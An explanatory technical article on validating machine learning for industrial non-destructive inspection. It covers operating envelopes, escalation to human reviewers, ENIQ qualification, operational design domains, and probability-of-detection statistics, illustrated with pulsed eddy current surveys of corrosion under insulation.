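# Operating Envelopes and Human Escalation for Machine Learning in Industrial Inspection

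## How a learned inspection system works and where a person enters

Non-destructive testing (NDT) examines equipment for cracks, corrosion and other defects without damaging it. Inspectors pass ultrasound through welds, take radiographs, photograph surfaces and induce electric currents in steel, and someone then interprets the recordings. Operators of refineries, power stations and factories have begun to use machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from examples, for part of this interpretation. They use the output to decide whether to send a crew to put up scaffolding and strip insulation.

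Software of this kind works well only in some circumstances, and operating envelopes and referral are two ways to deal with that. An operating envelope is a statement of the conditions (equipment, component, defect types, environment, data quality) for which the system's performance has been validated. Referral, or escalation, means passing a result to a person or a more reliable method instead of acting on the model's output. A reading is out-of-envelope if the validation did not cover its conditions or the kind of data it shows. Out-of-envelope readings are the obvious candidates for referral, but a doubtful reading from well inside the envelope can also be referred.

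### From a sensor reading to a stripped pipe

Corrosion under insulation is a good example to follow from start to finish. Water gets beneath the metal jacket of an insulated pipe, the paint breaks down, and the steel rusts out of sight. An operator can always strip the insulation and look, but this is expensive and the steel underneath often turns out to be sound. Burch (2021), in *HOIS/OGTC Guidelines for in-situ inspection of corrosion under insulation (CUI)*, estimates that stripping, preparing and re-insulating ten metres of 8-inch pipe on Norwegian offshore installations costs roughly £8,000 to £20,000 in 2017 prices.

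In an invented example, an operator surveys 10,000 places on its insulated pipework each year, and 100 of them have severe wall loss. Surveying a place from outside costs £100. A desk review, in which a qualified person examines the recorded data without going to the equipment, costs £50, and opening the insulation costs £1,000. Leaving a severe place closed carries a 5% chance of a £10 million leak, an expected loss of £500,000. Opening the insulation at all 10,000 places would cost £10 million a year, as much as one leak, so the operator wants to open only some of them.

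One common way to survey from outside uses pulsed eddy currents. A technician places a probe on the jacket, and a coil in the probe carries a steady current whose magnetic field reaches through the insulation into the steel. The instrument then cuts the current. The collapsing field sets up eddy currents, which are loops of electric current, in the pipe wall; they migrate through the wall and die away fast once they reach the far side. While they last, a receiving coil picks up the field they produce, and the instrument plots the logarithm of the voltage against time. The curve bends downwards at the moment the currents arrive at the far side. Burch gives the time of that bend as

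τ = μσd²

where μ is the steel's magnetic permeability, σ its electrical conductivity and d the average thickness of the wall beneath the probe. A calibration reading at a place with thickness d₀ removes the unknown μσ and leaves d/d₀ = √(τ/τ₀). So if the bend comes at 64% of the calibration time, the wall has 80% of its calibration thickness.

The thickness d is an average over the probe's footprint, which is wider than the insulation is thick. With simple averaging, a pit that removes half the wall over a quarter of the footprint appears as a loss of about 12%. The formula also holds only if μ is constant, because a patch of steel that magnetises differently shifts the bend just as a thin patch would.

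In a conventional survey, an analyst looks at the curves, or at a colour map of thicknesses made from them. In a learned system, a model scores how closely each recorded curve resembles curves from severely corroded pipe, and the curve is flagged or not depending on a threshold. A person or a rule then decides on the response, which may be scaffolding, stripping, a repeat measurement, or no action.

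Burch describes a survey that went through every step of this chain without machine learning. In 2018 a North Sea operator had technicians on ropes scan about 40 metres of a live gas riser, a vertical pipe with a nominal wall of 16.6 mm under 55 mm of insulation. The scan took two weeks. The lowest reading was 12.7 mm, so the operator stripped the insulation, found blisters of rust up to 15–20 mm high, cleaned them off and measured the bare steel with ultrasound. The thinnest point was 10.7 mm. The survey had led the crew to the right place but understated the wall loss by a third, possibly because of the averaging, though Burch notes that a thin calibration point could also explain it.

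*A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto, 2021) divides inspection into setting up, presenting the item, searching it, deciding and responding. It summarises a 2019 review by Agnisarman and colleagues, in which automated systems supported the search, and the more advanced ones classified flaws, but none supported the decision. That review is now seven years old, but deciding what to do about a thin patch on a pipe still depends on what the pipe carries, when the next shutdown falls and who repaired it last, and none of that is in the eddy current signal. The paper also cites an estimate that up to half of the knowledge inspectors use appears in no written procedure.

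The person is not a perfect reference either. The same paper cites error rates of 20% to 30% for human visual inspection, from a 2012 review. Those rates do not transfer to reading decay curves, which is a different job from looking at surfaces, but they make the invented example's assumption that the desk reviewer finds 90% of severe cases look reasonable.

### Misses, false calls and the frozen model

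A miss is a defect that should have been reported but was not, and a false call is a report of a defect where there is none. In the invented example, the model finds 95% of severe places and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Across all 10,000 places, that gives 95 correct flags, 5 misses and 495 false calls. About one in six of the 590 flags is correct, because sound places outnumber severe ones by 99 to 1. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the five missed defects but produce more false calls.

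The 95% is a probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a defect of a given size and type. Small defects are harder to find than large ones, so a single number summarizes a curve. In an early trial that Burch reports, pulsed eddy current inspection through 100 mm of insulation detected every corroded area that had lost more than half the wall thickness and missed every area that had lost less. Wall thickness, insulation, cladding and the shape of the corrosion all affect the curve, and Burch states plainly that no method has a single POD, even on straight pipe. Because trials include a limited number of defects, inspection engineers often ask for evidence giving 95% confidence that the POD is at least 90%, known as the 90/95 requirement.

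A model usually gets its rules through supervised learning. Developers collect recorded signals with known answers, for instance from pipes that were later stripped and measured. The software predicts an answer for each signal, compares it with the true one and repeatedly adjusts its internal parameters to shrink the error. The main guidance on qualifying such systems comes from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which is led by nuclear utilities. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), also known as Recommended Practice 13, separates the training data from a test dataset, which developers use to check the model on unfamiliar signals, and from a qualification dataset, which an independent qualification body designs and controls. The separation guards against overfitting, where a model does well on the data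 its developers used and badly on anything else.

ENIQ also requires a frozen model, one whose parameters no longer change, so that the version tested is the version used. A vendor may let a second copy keep learning from new inspections, but that copy's results must not be used in live inspections until it has been qualified as a new revision.

A frozen model always gives the same curve the same score, but its POD can still change because it also depends on the incoming data, and conditions in the plant can change. ENIQ expects a model's performance to be "directly observable in the qualification" and to remain unaltered in the field, unlike that of human inspectors, who vary from day to day. This is true of the software's scoring but not necessarily of its POD.

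### Four ways to divide the reading

How much a model's miss matters depends on whether a person also checks that location. ENIQ's Recommended Practice 13 describes four uses of a model, which differ mainly in what happens to the locations the model doesn't flag.

| Use of the model | What a person reads | What an unflagged place rests on | What ENIQ wants qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second check | Everything, without the model's results | The human analyst | The model, since its results may sway the analyst in practice |
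| Aid to the analyst | Everything, with the model's alerts in view | The human analyst | The model, since its alerts influence the analyst |
| Filter | Only the areas the model flags | The model | Detection and positioning, plus characterisation and sizing if the model does them |
| Fully autonomous analysis | Nothing | The model | Detection, positioning, characterisation and sizing |

The hypothetical operator uses the filter arrangement, so its reviewers check only the 590 flagged places and the 800 out-of-envelope readings (8% of the total). Because the two groups may overlap, that is at most 1,390 desk reviews. Either arrangement in which an analyst reads everything would require 10,000.

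ENIQ rejects the argument that, because the ordinary human analysis still takes place, a second check needs no qualification. People who know what the software found may let it influence their own reading, which turns the second check into an aid. An aid can likewise become a filter. An analyst who uses the model as an aid faces 9,410 unflagged curves, of which five are severe, and is unlikely to still be reading carefully after a few thousand sound ones. The model is then working as a filter, and nobody has examined whether it is good enough for that job.

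ENIQ writes that a model used as a filter takes over responsibility for areas without indications. This responsibility is technical, in that no later step will catch a severe place the model misses, but the model cannot be held accountable for a leak. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* keeps responsibility for inspection outcomes with qualified personnel and organisations, whatever the software does. For nuclear plants in the European Union, Switzerland and Great Britain, ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) makes the plant operator responsible for the adequacy of inspections and for giving the regulator the evidence. An operator who moves from an aid to a filter therefore keeps the same accountability, but no longer has an analyst reading each unflagged place and must rely on evidence about the model's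 POD instead.

### Why a model can fail without warning

An ordinary trained model returns a score for any input. Galvanised steel jacketing, for example, distorts pulsed eddy current signals. If a model was trained only on pipes jacketed in stainless steel, its score for a pipe jacketed in galvanised steel may be worthless, yet it will look the same on the screen as a reliable score.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives several reasons why such scores go wrong. Training data may have gaps. Learning methods favour common cases and make more mistakes on rare ones, so error rates climb if the rare cases become common. Developers who lack real examples of dangerous situations often simulate them, and simulated data differ from real data. A model may also rely on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. For example, one system for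 telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A pipework model could make the same kind of mistake if most of its severe examples came from one site and one probe, because it might have learned to recognise the probe rather than the severity.

This is dangerous in inspection because false calls are easier to discover than misses. After a false call, a crew strips the insulation and finds good steel, so the mistake is recorded. When a filter misses a severe place, no crew goes, and in the database that place looks like the 9,405 sound places that the model correctly left alone. The operator learns of the miss from a later inspection or from the leak.

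ENIQ's partial remedy is for operators to watch for a rise in false calls. Sound places give far more opportunities for error than severe ones (9,900 against 100 in the invented example), so a model that meets unfamiliar data should first show the trouble as extra false calls. This is sensible advice, but it depends on which way the unfamiliar data push the score. Suppose a new batch of pipes has thicker insulation. The footprint grows, local pits average out and look shallower, and severe places drift towards the sound end of the scale. Misses rise while false calls stay the same or fall, so an operator watching only the false call rate could wrongly conclude that the model was working well.

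So the operator needs protection that works before errors surface. A stated envelope lets an engineer exclude the galvanised lines before anyone surveys them. The validation is also meaningless without one, since ENIQ treats a qualification as valid only within its defined boundaries. But plant records are sometimes wrong, and conditions change between surveys, so the operator also needs a way to detect readings that fall outside the envelope. The National Academies describe the ideal as a detector that can tell whether the system is inside its operating domain and prevents operation when it is not, and add that a detector built with machine learning will also make errors.

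The invented example produces 800 refused readings a year, and without a named reviewer and a budget for them, the easiest course is to accept the model's score after all. Even with both, desk review may not be enough. A reviewer can spot a bad recording or a curve distorted by the cladding, but cannot recover a pit that the sensor averaged away, because the recording never contained that information. Those places need another inspection method, or the jacket has to be opened.

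### The written conditions, the training data and the region of accuracy

People in this field often call a reading "in domain", which can mean that it meets the conditions an engineer wrote down, that it resembles the training data, or that the model gets readings like it right. A reading often satisfies some of these criteria but not others.

Suppose the hypothetical operator's engineer has written these limits: straight carbon-steel pipe, wall thickness between 6 and 16 mm, insulation up to 100 mm, and cladding of stainless steel or aluminium. The distribution of the training data is separate from these limits and depends on which pipes the files came from and in what proportions. Perhaps nine in ten have 50 mm of insulation. Testing is needed to estimate where the model is accurate, because no one can determine that from the written limits or the training files.

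A thin-walled pipe under 100 mm of insulation meets every written condition, but the model was trained on few examples like it. There is also reason to expect worse results on such a pipe, since the electromagnetic methods in Burch's trials had a higher POD through 50 mm of insulation than through 100 mm, and on 15 mm walls than on 6.4 mm walls. Chicken wire, which installers sometimes use inside insulation, also lowered the POD in those trials. The engineer's conditions do not mention it, so a pipe with wire in its insulation meets them too, although the training data may have contained no such signal. The National Academies say more generally that systems in open-ended settings will encounter novel things even inside their stated domain.

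A model may miss narrow pits even when they fall within the written conditions and are common in the training data, because the sensor's footprint blurs them into the surrounding steel. More examples of the same blurred signal would not help much.

A model may also work well outside its written envelope, for example on a pipe with an 18 mm wall. Learned models rely on smoothness, meaning that an input between known examples should get an answer between theirs, and their answers sometimes remain accurate slightly beyond those examples. But the operator has no evidence about 18 mm walls, so the reading is out-of-envelope and goes to referral until somebody runs the trials.

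The engineer uses those trials to match the written conditions to the region of accuracy. For example, the engineer cuts the insulation limit to 75 mm if POD falls short on thicker insulation, or raises the wall limit to 20 mm if the thicker pipes test well. Retraining on more varied data can enlarge the region of accuracy, but it produces a different model, so the old trial results no longer apply.

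## Writing down the conditions the system is approved for

The hypothetical engineer's limits on pipe, wall thickness, insulation and cladding are the first draft of an operating envelope. To finish it, the engineer has to work out what else affects the signal, how far each factor can vary, and how the survey crew will know on the day whether conditions are within those limits. The nuclear industry developed a procedure for this for conventional inspection, and most of it also applies to machine learning.

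The engineer sets the result out in a technical justification, ENIQ's term for a written argument, with evidence, that an inspection can do what its owner claims. ENIQ (2010), in guidance since replaced by a 2018 issue, gives the sample claim that an ultrasonic procedure will reliably find certain fatigue cracks in austenitic stainless steel pipes 100 to 200 mm in diameter with walls 20 to 60 mm thick. The claim covers cracks that run around the pipe, are more than 5 mm high and more than 15 mm long, and tilt no more than 5° from the through-wall direction. It already defines an operating envelope, because it excludes a 250 mm pipe or a crack tilted at 10°.

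### Sorting out what matters

The engineer starts by listing everything that might change the result, which ENIQ calls the influential parameters. Some describe the component, the defects and the performance the operator needs. For a pulsed eddy current survey, these include the pipe's diameter and wall, the insulation and jacket, the temperature, the steel's magnetic properties, any supports nearby and the shape of the wall loss. Others describe the procedure and equipment, such as the coil, the pulse length, the number of repeat readings and the software.

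The conditions to list depend on the inspection technique. ENIQ's *Qualification of Inspection Techniques using Full Matrix Capture (FMC)* (2025) identifies parameters specific to one family of ultrasonic methods. Operators outside the nuclear industry can draw on ENIQ (2025), which adapts the qualification methodology to other components and includes an example on eddy current inspection of condenser boiler tubes.

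The next step is to identify the essential parameters, the few that significantly affect the outcome. ENIQ's 2010 guidance divides these into two sets. "Set 1" parameters strongly affect the result and need detailed evidence. "Set 2" parameters matter only if they stray far from their specified values, so a short comment and regular calibration are usually enough. In the invented survey, insulation thickness belongs in Set 1, and the accuracy of the instrument's clock probably belongs in Set 2.

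Steel conducts electricity less well as it warms. The bend in the decay curve comes at τ = μσd², so it comes earlier for a hot pipe than for the same pipe cold, and the hot pipe looks thinner. The effect cancels if the calibration point is equally hot, so the error depends on the difference in temperature between the two places. Apparent thickness varies with the square root of conductivity, so a cooler place that conducts 10% better than the calibration point looks about 5% thicker than it is. In carbon steel that takes a difference of roughly 25 °C. If a learned model reads the raw curve without this correction, the engineer needs a limit on the temperature itself as well as on the difference.

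Machine learning adds its own parameters, which ENIQ's guidance lists as the choice of algorithm, the datasets, and how the developers selected those datasets and kept them independent of one another. ENIQ doesn't expect anyone to justify every number inside a network. Once the developers have frozen the model, the engineer can treat it like other inspection software, with a version number and a record of revisions. But ENIQ expects the evidence to come more from experiments than from physical reasoning, so approving a range of conditions takes more trials. With conventional analysis, an engineer can often justify extending approval from a 10 mm wall to a 12 mm wall on paper, but evidence of a model's behaviour at 12 mm mostly has to come from trials at or near that thickness.

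### Ranges, tolerances and checks

The engineer then sets a range for each essential parameter. Procedures often name a single value instead, because it is cheaper to show that one set-up works. ENIQ's 2010 guidance notes that if the justification covers only that value, a later change may invalidate the qualification. It suggests recording both the value in the procedure and the wider range that the evidence supports. A single value may be enough for a one-off inspection. The invented operator surveys its pipework every year and will eventually have to replace its probes, so it has a reason to pay for evidence that covers a range.

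A limit also has to allow for error in whatever the crew measures. A technician can estimate insulation thickness by measuring the jacket's circumference with a tape. On a pipe 219 mm across, a circumference of 1,250 mm means a jacket diameter of 398 mm and about 89 mm of insulation. If this method can be wrong by 10 mm and the trials stopped at 100 mm, the crew should refuse anything that measures more than 90 mm. Pipe walls raise a similar problem. Mills commonly allow walls to be up to 12.5% thinner than nominal, so a nominal 6.4 mm pipe may have left the factory at 5.6 mm. The envelope has to state whether its 6 mm limit is nominal or measured.

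Each limit needs a method of checking, because a limit that nobody can check gives no protection. Under ENIQ's methodology, calibration or similar requirements must keep the equipment's essential parameters within their boundaries. Finally, the engineer should list what the envelope excludes, including things that a reader might assume it covers. The example below shows how the result might look for the invented survey, and all its numbers are also invented.

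| Parameter | Approved range | How the crew checks it | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe diameter | 100 to 600 mm, straight runs | Line list, before the survey | Bends, tees, reducers |
| Wall thickness | 6 to 16 mm nominal | Piping specification, plus an ultrasonic reading on bare steel at the calibration point | Lines with no thickness on record |
| Insulation and jacket | Up to 90 mm as measured; stainless steel or aluminium jacket | Tape round the jacket; a magnet, which sticks to galvanised steel | Galvanised jackets, wire netting |
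| Temperature | 0 to 150 °C, and within 25 °C of the calibration point | Process records for the hour of the survey | Lines that heat or cool during the survey |
| Sensor and software | One probe model, one instrument release, one frozen model version | Version numbers in each data file | Every other version |
| Distance to supports | At least 300 mm from supports, flanges and welded attachments | Technician measures and photographs it | Anything nearer |
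| Shape of wall loss | Patches at least 150 mm across | None: the insulation hides it | Narrow pits, cracks |
| Signal quality | Three repeat curves that agree within 5% | Instrument compares them on the spot | Readings that still disagree after a retake |

Unlike the other rows, the row for the shape of wall loss has no effect on which readings the model receives, because a crew can't turn away a narrow pit that it doesn't know about. It only restricts what the operator may claim. Pits therefore need separate treatment. For example, a corrosion engineer could take the lines most prone to pitting out of the survey and have them inspected by another method. ENIQ's methodology recognises defects that operators have already found or have reason to expect. Qualification is impossible under this methodology if nobody can specify the types and positions of defects.

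The steel's magnetic permeability affects the signal but doesn't appear in the table, because the crew has no practical way to measure it through the jacket. Under ENIQ's 2010 guidance, the engineer should state that no value is available for such a parameter and explain why. Where plant data are missing, the guidance recommends assuming a value and testing how much the result depends on it. A patch with 10% higher permeability than the calibration point would look about 5% thicker than it is, as it would with 10% higher conductivity.

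Strict limits cost money. In the invented example, 8% of readings fall outside the envelope, and desk reviews of them cost £40,000 a year. An engineer who adds a cautious limit without evidence that it matters therefore adds about £5,000 a year for each extra 1% of readings it excludes, not counting the cost of opening insulation.

### How aviation describes the same thing

Aviation engineers borrowed the term operational design domain (ODD) from the car industry. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues start with the conditions under which the whole aircraft must work and allocate a portion of them to each part of the system. The portion allocated to a learned component is its ODD. They describe the ODD with environmental parameters such as air temperature, operational parameters such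 as altitude, and system health parameters, which specify whether the component must still work when something has worn or failed.

Their example is a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft can fly safely. A learned component handles take-off at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, and at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound). There are too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train on, so the model inside the component covers only sea level and above. The component must still handle airports below sea level, which it does by passing those take-offs to another function. Heavy cargo aircraft are then found to exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so either the component was never meant for them or someone left out a requirement.

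The same nesting applies to the pipework. A line at 180 °C is outside the model's domain, but the inspection system must still handle it, by referring it to a person. The crew should therefore include such lines in the survey.

Kaakai and colleagues also sort the data that a system will meet. The pipework cases in the last column are invented.

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example | Pipework equivalent |
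|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Well inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet | 10 mm wall, 50 mm of insulation |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | 10 mm wall at the insulation limit |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level | 6 mm wall at the insulation limit |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet | 18 mm wall |
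| Inlier | Outside, but a data error puts it inside | The same flight, with the altitude wrongly scaled to 2,000 feet | 150 mm of insulation that the plant records list as 50 mm |
| Novelty | Inside on every listed parameter, but outside on one that the list omits | Take-off in unusually warm air, when the list omits air temperature | Wire netting, when the list omits it |

Outliers are easy to catch if the crew measures the right things. Catching inliers takes a second, independent source, so it is worth measuring round the jacket with a tape even when the plant records give a thickness. Novelty is much harder to catch, and Kaakai and colleagues concede that monitoring may miss it entirely, because any feature the system could monitor would already be on the list of parameters. Their main remedy is to identify the parameters thoroughly at the start, and service experience then shows where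 the list was wrong.

The system health group in Kaakai and colleagues' scheme points to a gap in the invented table. The signal-quality row would catch an erratic probe, but it would pass a worn probe that reads 5% high every time, since the probe's three curves agree with each other. A daily reading on a steel plate of known thickness would catch the worn probe. The scheme is a classification that engineers developed by consensus for a standard. Kaakai and colleagues say that trials on real applications are under way, but they report no measurements of whether the scheme prevents failures.

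### Whose domain is it?

Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that all this effort may be misdirected. People describe a domain with concepts such as weather and road layout, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers, so the conditions that are hard for a person need not be the ones that are hard for the network. Ryan and McDermid think that refining the written domain, widening the tests and adding training data will close some gaps but may also create false confidence. Their examples are a piece of street art that an image recogniser labelled as a bus, and the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

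The mismatch is easy to reproduce in the pipework. Suppose the model receives each decay curve as 200 voltages. Two pipes can satisfy every row of the table and give quite different curves because one has wire netting that nobody recorded. Pipes that an engineer would describe differently can also give nearly the same curve. By the formula, for example, a sound pipe somewhat warmer than the calibration point gives a curve similar to that of a thinned pipe at the calibration temperature.

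Ryan and McDermid propose to examine the trained model, work out where it performs well, and translate the answer into terms that safety engineers can use. They would retrain only if a gap carries a severe risk and no other measure deals with it better. For the pipework, an engineer might take recorded curves from severe places, alter them in small steps to imitate thicker insulation or a hotter wall, and note where the score drops below the threshold. This would show limits that nobody had thought to write down. But Ryan and McDermid admit they are unsure how feasible the approach is, and the hard part is translating between the model's numbers and physical conditions. Their two-page position paper contains no experiment. A decay curve is an easier case than a street scene, because an equation links the wall to the curve.

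The written envelope states the conditions in which trials measured performance. If the trials sampled those conditions properly, the measurements hold, within their statistical limits, however the network gets its answers. A written envelope also helps with planning. A planner has to decide in January which lines the model will read in June, with only drawings and records to go on because there are no curves to examine yet.

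A third reply is that automatic checks on the signal can't replace the written limits. When thick insulation has averaged a pit away, the curve may look ordinary, but a tape measure will still show that the insulation is too thick. Ryan and McDermid would probably agree, because they too begin from a human-defined domain and then refine it. Their objection still applies to an operator who treats a completed table as proof that the model works everywhere within its limits.

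### Limits that hold separately and fail together

One reason the table doesn't work everywhere, unrelated to neural networks, is that it sets limits one row at a time. A place can be acceptable on every row yet combine conditions that nobody has tried together.

Eight factors at three levels each (low, middle and high) give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. An engineer who starts from the middle of every range and varies one factor at a time tests 17 of them. Fixing the sensor and software at one version, as the table does, cuts the total to 2,187. Even if the operator's 100 severe places a year all fell into different combinations, it would take about 22 years to see each one once.

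This matters mainly because the factors do not act independently. Suppose corrosion has removed half the wall thickness over 40% of the probe's footprint and, for simplicity, that the system flags any place where the averaged loss reaches 10%. The table below shows this patch in four situations.

| Situation | Apparent loss | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate insulation, same temperature as the calibration point | 20% | Yes |
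| Thicker insulation, so that the patch fills only 25% of a wider footprint | 12.5% | Yes |
| Moderate insulation, but cool enough to conduct 10% better | 16% | Yes |
| Thicker insulation and the cooler pipe together | 8% | No |

An engineer who tested insulation and temperature separately would approve both ranges and miss this patch. A joint limit would exclude it. For example, the envelope could allow insulation above 75 mm only where the pipe is within 10 °C of the calibration point, which brings the apparent loss back to nearly 11%. Joint limits make the table longer and harder for crews to follow, so the engineer should use them only for interactions known from physics or found in trials.

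Some combinations of conditions can be left out because they never occur. In the take-off example, one of these is Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, since there is no runway at that height. Similarly, the hypothetical operator may own no 100 mm pipe with a 16 mm wall.

Traditional qualification covers the rest by testing the worst cases. The engineer works out which defects and conditions are hardest for the sensor, tests those, and argues from physics that the system will find easier ones too. ENIQ's machine learning guidance warns that these worst cases may need adjusting for a learned model. A shallow pit under thick insulation is hard for any analyst, but the model might also miss a large, obvious patch of corrosion on a 500 mm pipe because its training data contained hardly any pipes that big. The trials therefore have to include some combinations that look easy.

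### Moving to a new site or a new job

Operators usually end up using a working system in new conditions. Under ENIQ's 2010 guidance, they can extend a qualification by comparing the essential parameters of the old and new situations. If these hardly differ, a written argument may be enough. The more they differ, the more likely it is that new trials are needed. For instance, a procedure qualified on welds in 150 mm ferritic steel pipe can often be extended to other diameters if the weld design and thickness are similar. The same reasoning can extend a qualification to another plant of similar design.

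For a learned model, the comparison has to include the training data. Suppose the invented operator buys a second site, where every line satisfies every row of the table. The contractor there fitted jackets with wide overlapping seams, which in places put a double layer of metal under the probe. No row mentions seams, because those at the first site were narrow and the model worked despite them. This is novelty in the aviation sense, and moving a model to a new site can easily introduce it. The cautious course is to treat all readings from the second site as out-of-envelope at first, survey some places that the site already plans to strip, and compare the model's scores with the condition of the bare steel.

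A change of use can invalidate the evidence for a system even if the pipes and probes stay the same. ENIQ counts the required performance among the parameters that define the situation. If the operator starts using the scores to find moderate wall loss and plan next year's painting, trials on severe loss provide little evidence of how well the system will do the new job. The same applies if a system approved as an aid to inspectors is later used to filter the data they review.

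ENIQ's 2010 guidance accepts that reasoning alone can justify small evolutionary improvements to equipment. This suits a software update that adds a file viewer, but not one that retrains the network, because the network's scores may change anywhere in the envelope even if the version number only goes from 3.1 to 3.2. Ryan and McDermid add that if retraining substantially shifts the region where the model works, the safety measures built around the old region also need revising. Under ENIQ's current methodology, a procedure's certificate can remain valid indefinitely, but the qualification body must assess every technical change.

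Not every change requires starting again. In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends a proportionate assessment of whether a change affects the inputs, the data quality, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. ONR based this recommendation on discussions of two computer-vision applications and notes that it isn't a formal regulatory position, but it gives an operator a sensible order of questions for the second site.

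### When nobody knows what the model was trained on

An operator might also skip training a model and send photographs of its pipework to a vision-language model, a general-purpose system trained on very large collections of images and text, which answers questions about a picture in words. The operator might ask, for example, whether a photograph shows signs that water has got beneath the jacket.

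With a general-purpose model, the engineer lacks most of what normally supports the procedure. ENIQ asks for a description of the dataset that lets a reviewer judge whether it covers the inspection target, contains representative flaws and sound areas, and is free of harmful bias. The operator usually has no such description and can't produce one. ONR notes that intellectual property can limit access to evidence even with specialist suppliers. There is also no equation like the one for eddy currents that relates the glare on a wet jacket to the model's answer.

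The operator therefore has to establish the envelope by testing. If the test photographs show dry aluminium jackets in daylight from one to three metres away, the envelope covers only those conditions. The photographs should be the operator's own and unpublished, because the model may have been trained on published ones and their captions. The envelope also has to specify several new parameters, such as the wording of the question, the image resolution, the settings that control randomness in the answers, and, most importantly, the model version. If the provider replaces the model but keeps the product name, the test results are for a model the operator no longer uses.

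ONR considers a narrow model, trained with supervision for one task such as finding defects in radiographs, easier for people to validate than a generative model used for many purposes. Broad training may help a general-purpose model cope with more conditions, in which case good results on wet and galvanised jackets would justify a wide envelope. Knowing what is in the training data wouldn't remove the need for those tests, but it would let an engineer exclude wet jackets on the first day if the data contained none. Without that knowledge, the engineer has to photograph wet jackets to find out whether the model fails on them.

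## Testing performance across the stated conditions

The engineer tests whether the model works throughout its envelope by running it on readings from places where someone has checked the true condition, then counting the hits and misses. Most of the work is deciding how many defects the test needs and which ones to include.

### What a perfect score proves

Detecting 10 out of 10 severe defects is weak evidence that a model's probability of detection (POD) is above 90%, because a model with a POD of 75% would do the same in about one in 18 such tests.

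The 90/95 requirement is to show with 95% confidence that the probability of detection (POD) is at least 90%. In aerospace, an inspector may have to meet it for a crack of critical size before certain hardware satisfies its design requirements, according to ASTM's explainer *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*. A system whose POD is exactly 90% finds n independent defects in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This probability is 0.052 for 28 defects and 0.047 for 29, the first value below 5%. Finding 29 out of 29 defects therefore meets the requirement, since a 90% system would do so less than one time in twenty, and a worse system even less often.

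Allowing one miss makes the trial longer. The probability that a 90% system misses at most one of n defects is 0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. This is 0.052 for 45 defects and 0.048 for 46, so the trial needs 46 defects. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Defects in the trial | Misses allowed | Chance that a model with a true POD of 95% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% |
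| 61 | 2 | 41% |
| 179 | 11 | about 80% |

Although the invented model's POD of 95% exceeds the requirement, the model would fail the 29-defect trial more than three times out of four. Repeating the trial with another 29 defects, as an operator who believes in the model will be tempted to do, weakens the confidence that the requirement was supposed to give. A system with a POD of exactly 90% has about a 21% chance of passing at least one of five such trials. The engineer should fix the size of the trial and the number of attempts beforehand, and one larger trial is usually better than repeated smaller ones.

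The arithmetic also assumes that the defects are independent. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, point out that four inspectors reading the same 100 flaws provide less information than one inspector reading 400 different flaws. Running a frozen model on the same file again adds no information, because the score is the same.

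ASTM (2023), the current standard for analysing hit/miss data, limits a demonstrated POD to "a specific set of examination parameters". Read strictly, this requires a separate trial for every combination of conditions. The eight factors at three levels in the pipework envelope give 6,561 combinations, which would need about 190,000 defects at 29 per combination. The hypothetical operator has 100 severe places a year, so collecting them would take about 1,900 years. Even then, a model with a POD of 95% everywhere would fail the trial in about three quarters of the combinations.

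### Fitting a curve

One economy is to stop treating each defect size as a separate question. An engineer could sort the defects into size ranges and calculate the fraction found in each, but Statistical Engineering's *How hit/miss models work* explains why this wastes data: narrow ranges leave too few defects in each to estimate a POD, and wide ranges blur the effect of size. The usual alternative is to fit a smooth curve to all the defects at once. A common choice is the logistic curve,

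ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ ln a

where a is the defect's size, p is the POD at that size, and β₀ and β₁ are numbers to estimate. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of detection, and it rises in a straight line as ln a rises. Converted back to p, it gives an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1.

Software finds β₀ and β₁ by maximum likelihood. For any trial pair of values, the curve gives each defect a probability of detection. A defect with a probability of 0.8 contributes a factor of 0.8 if the system found it and 0.2 if the system missed it. The product of these factors is the probability of the observed hits and misses, and the software chooses the pair that maximizes it.

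*Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues, 2026) fits such a curve to a neural network that looks for fatigue cracks in photographs, using 239 photographs of cracks of known length that were kept out of training. The fitted values are β₀ = −1.890 and β₁ = 0.858, with a in millimetres. The curve gives a POD of 52% for a 10 mm crack and 89% for a 100 mm crack, and it reaches 90% at about 117 mm, the size engineers call a₉₀.

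A curve fitted to a limited number of defects is uncertain, so the engineer also needs a lower bound. Kompanets and colleagues compare every other pair (β₀, β₁) with the best one and keep those for which twice the difference in log-likelihood is at most 5.99, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Each remaining pair gives a curve, and the lower bound at each crack size is the lowest value among these curves. The size at which this bound reaches 90% is a₉₀/₉₅, which is the curve's version of the 90/95 requirement, the smallest defect for which the data support a 90% POD with 95% confidence.

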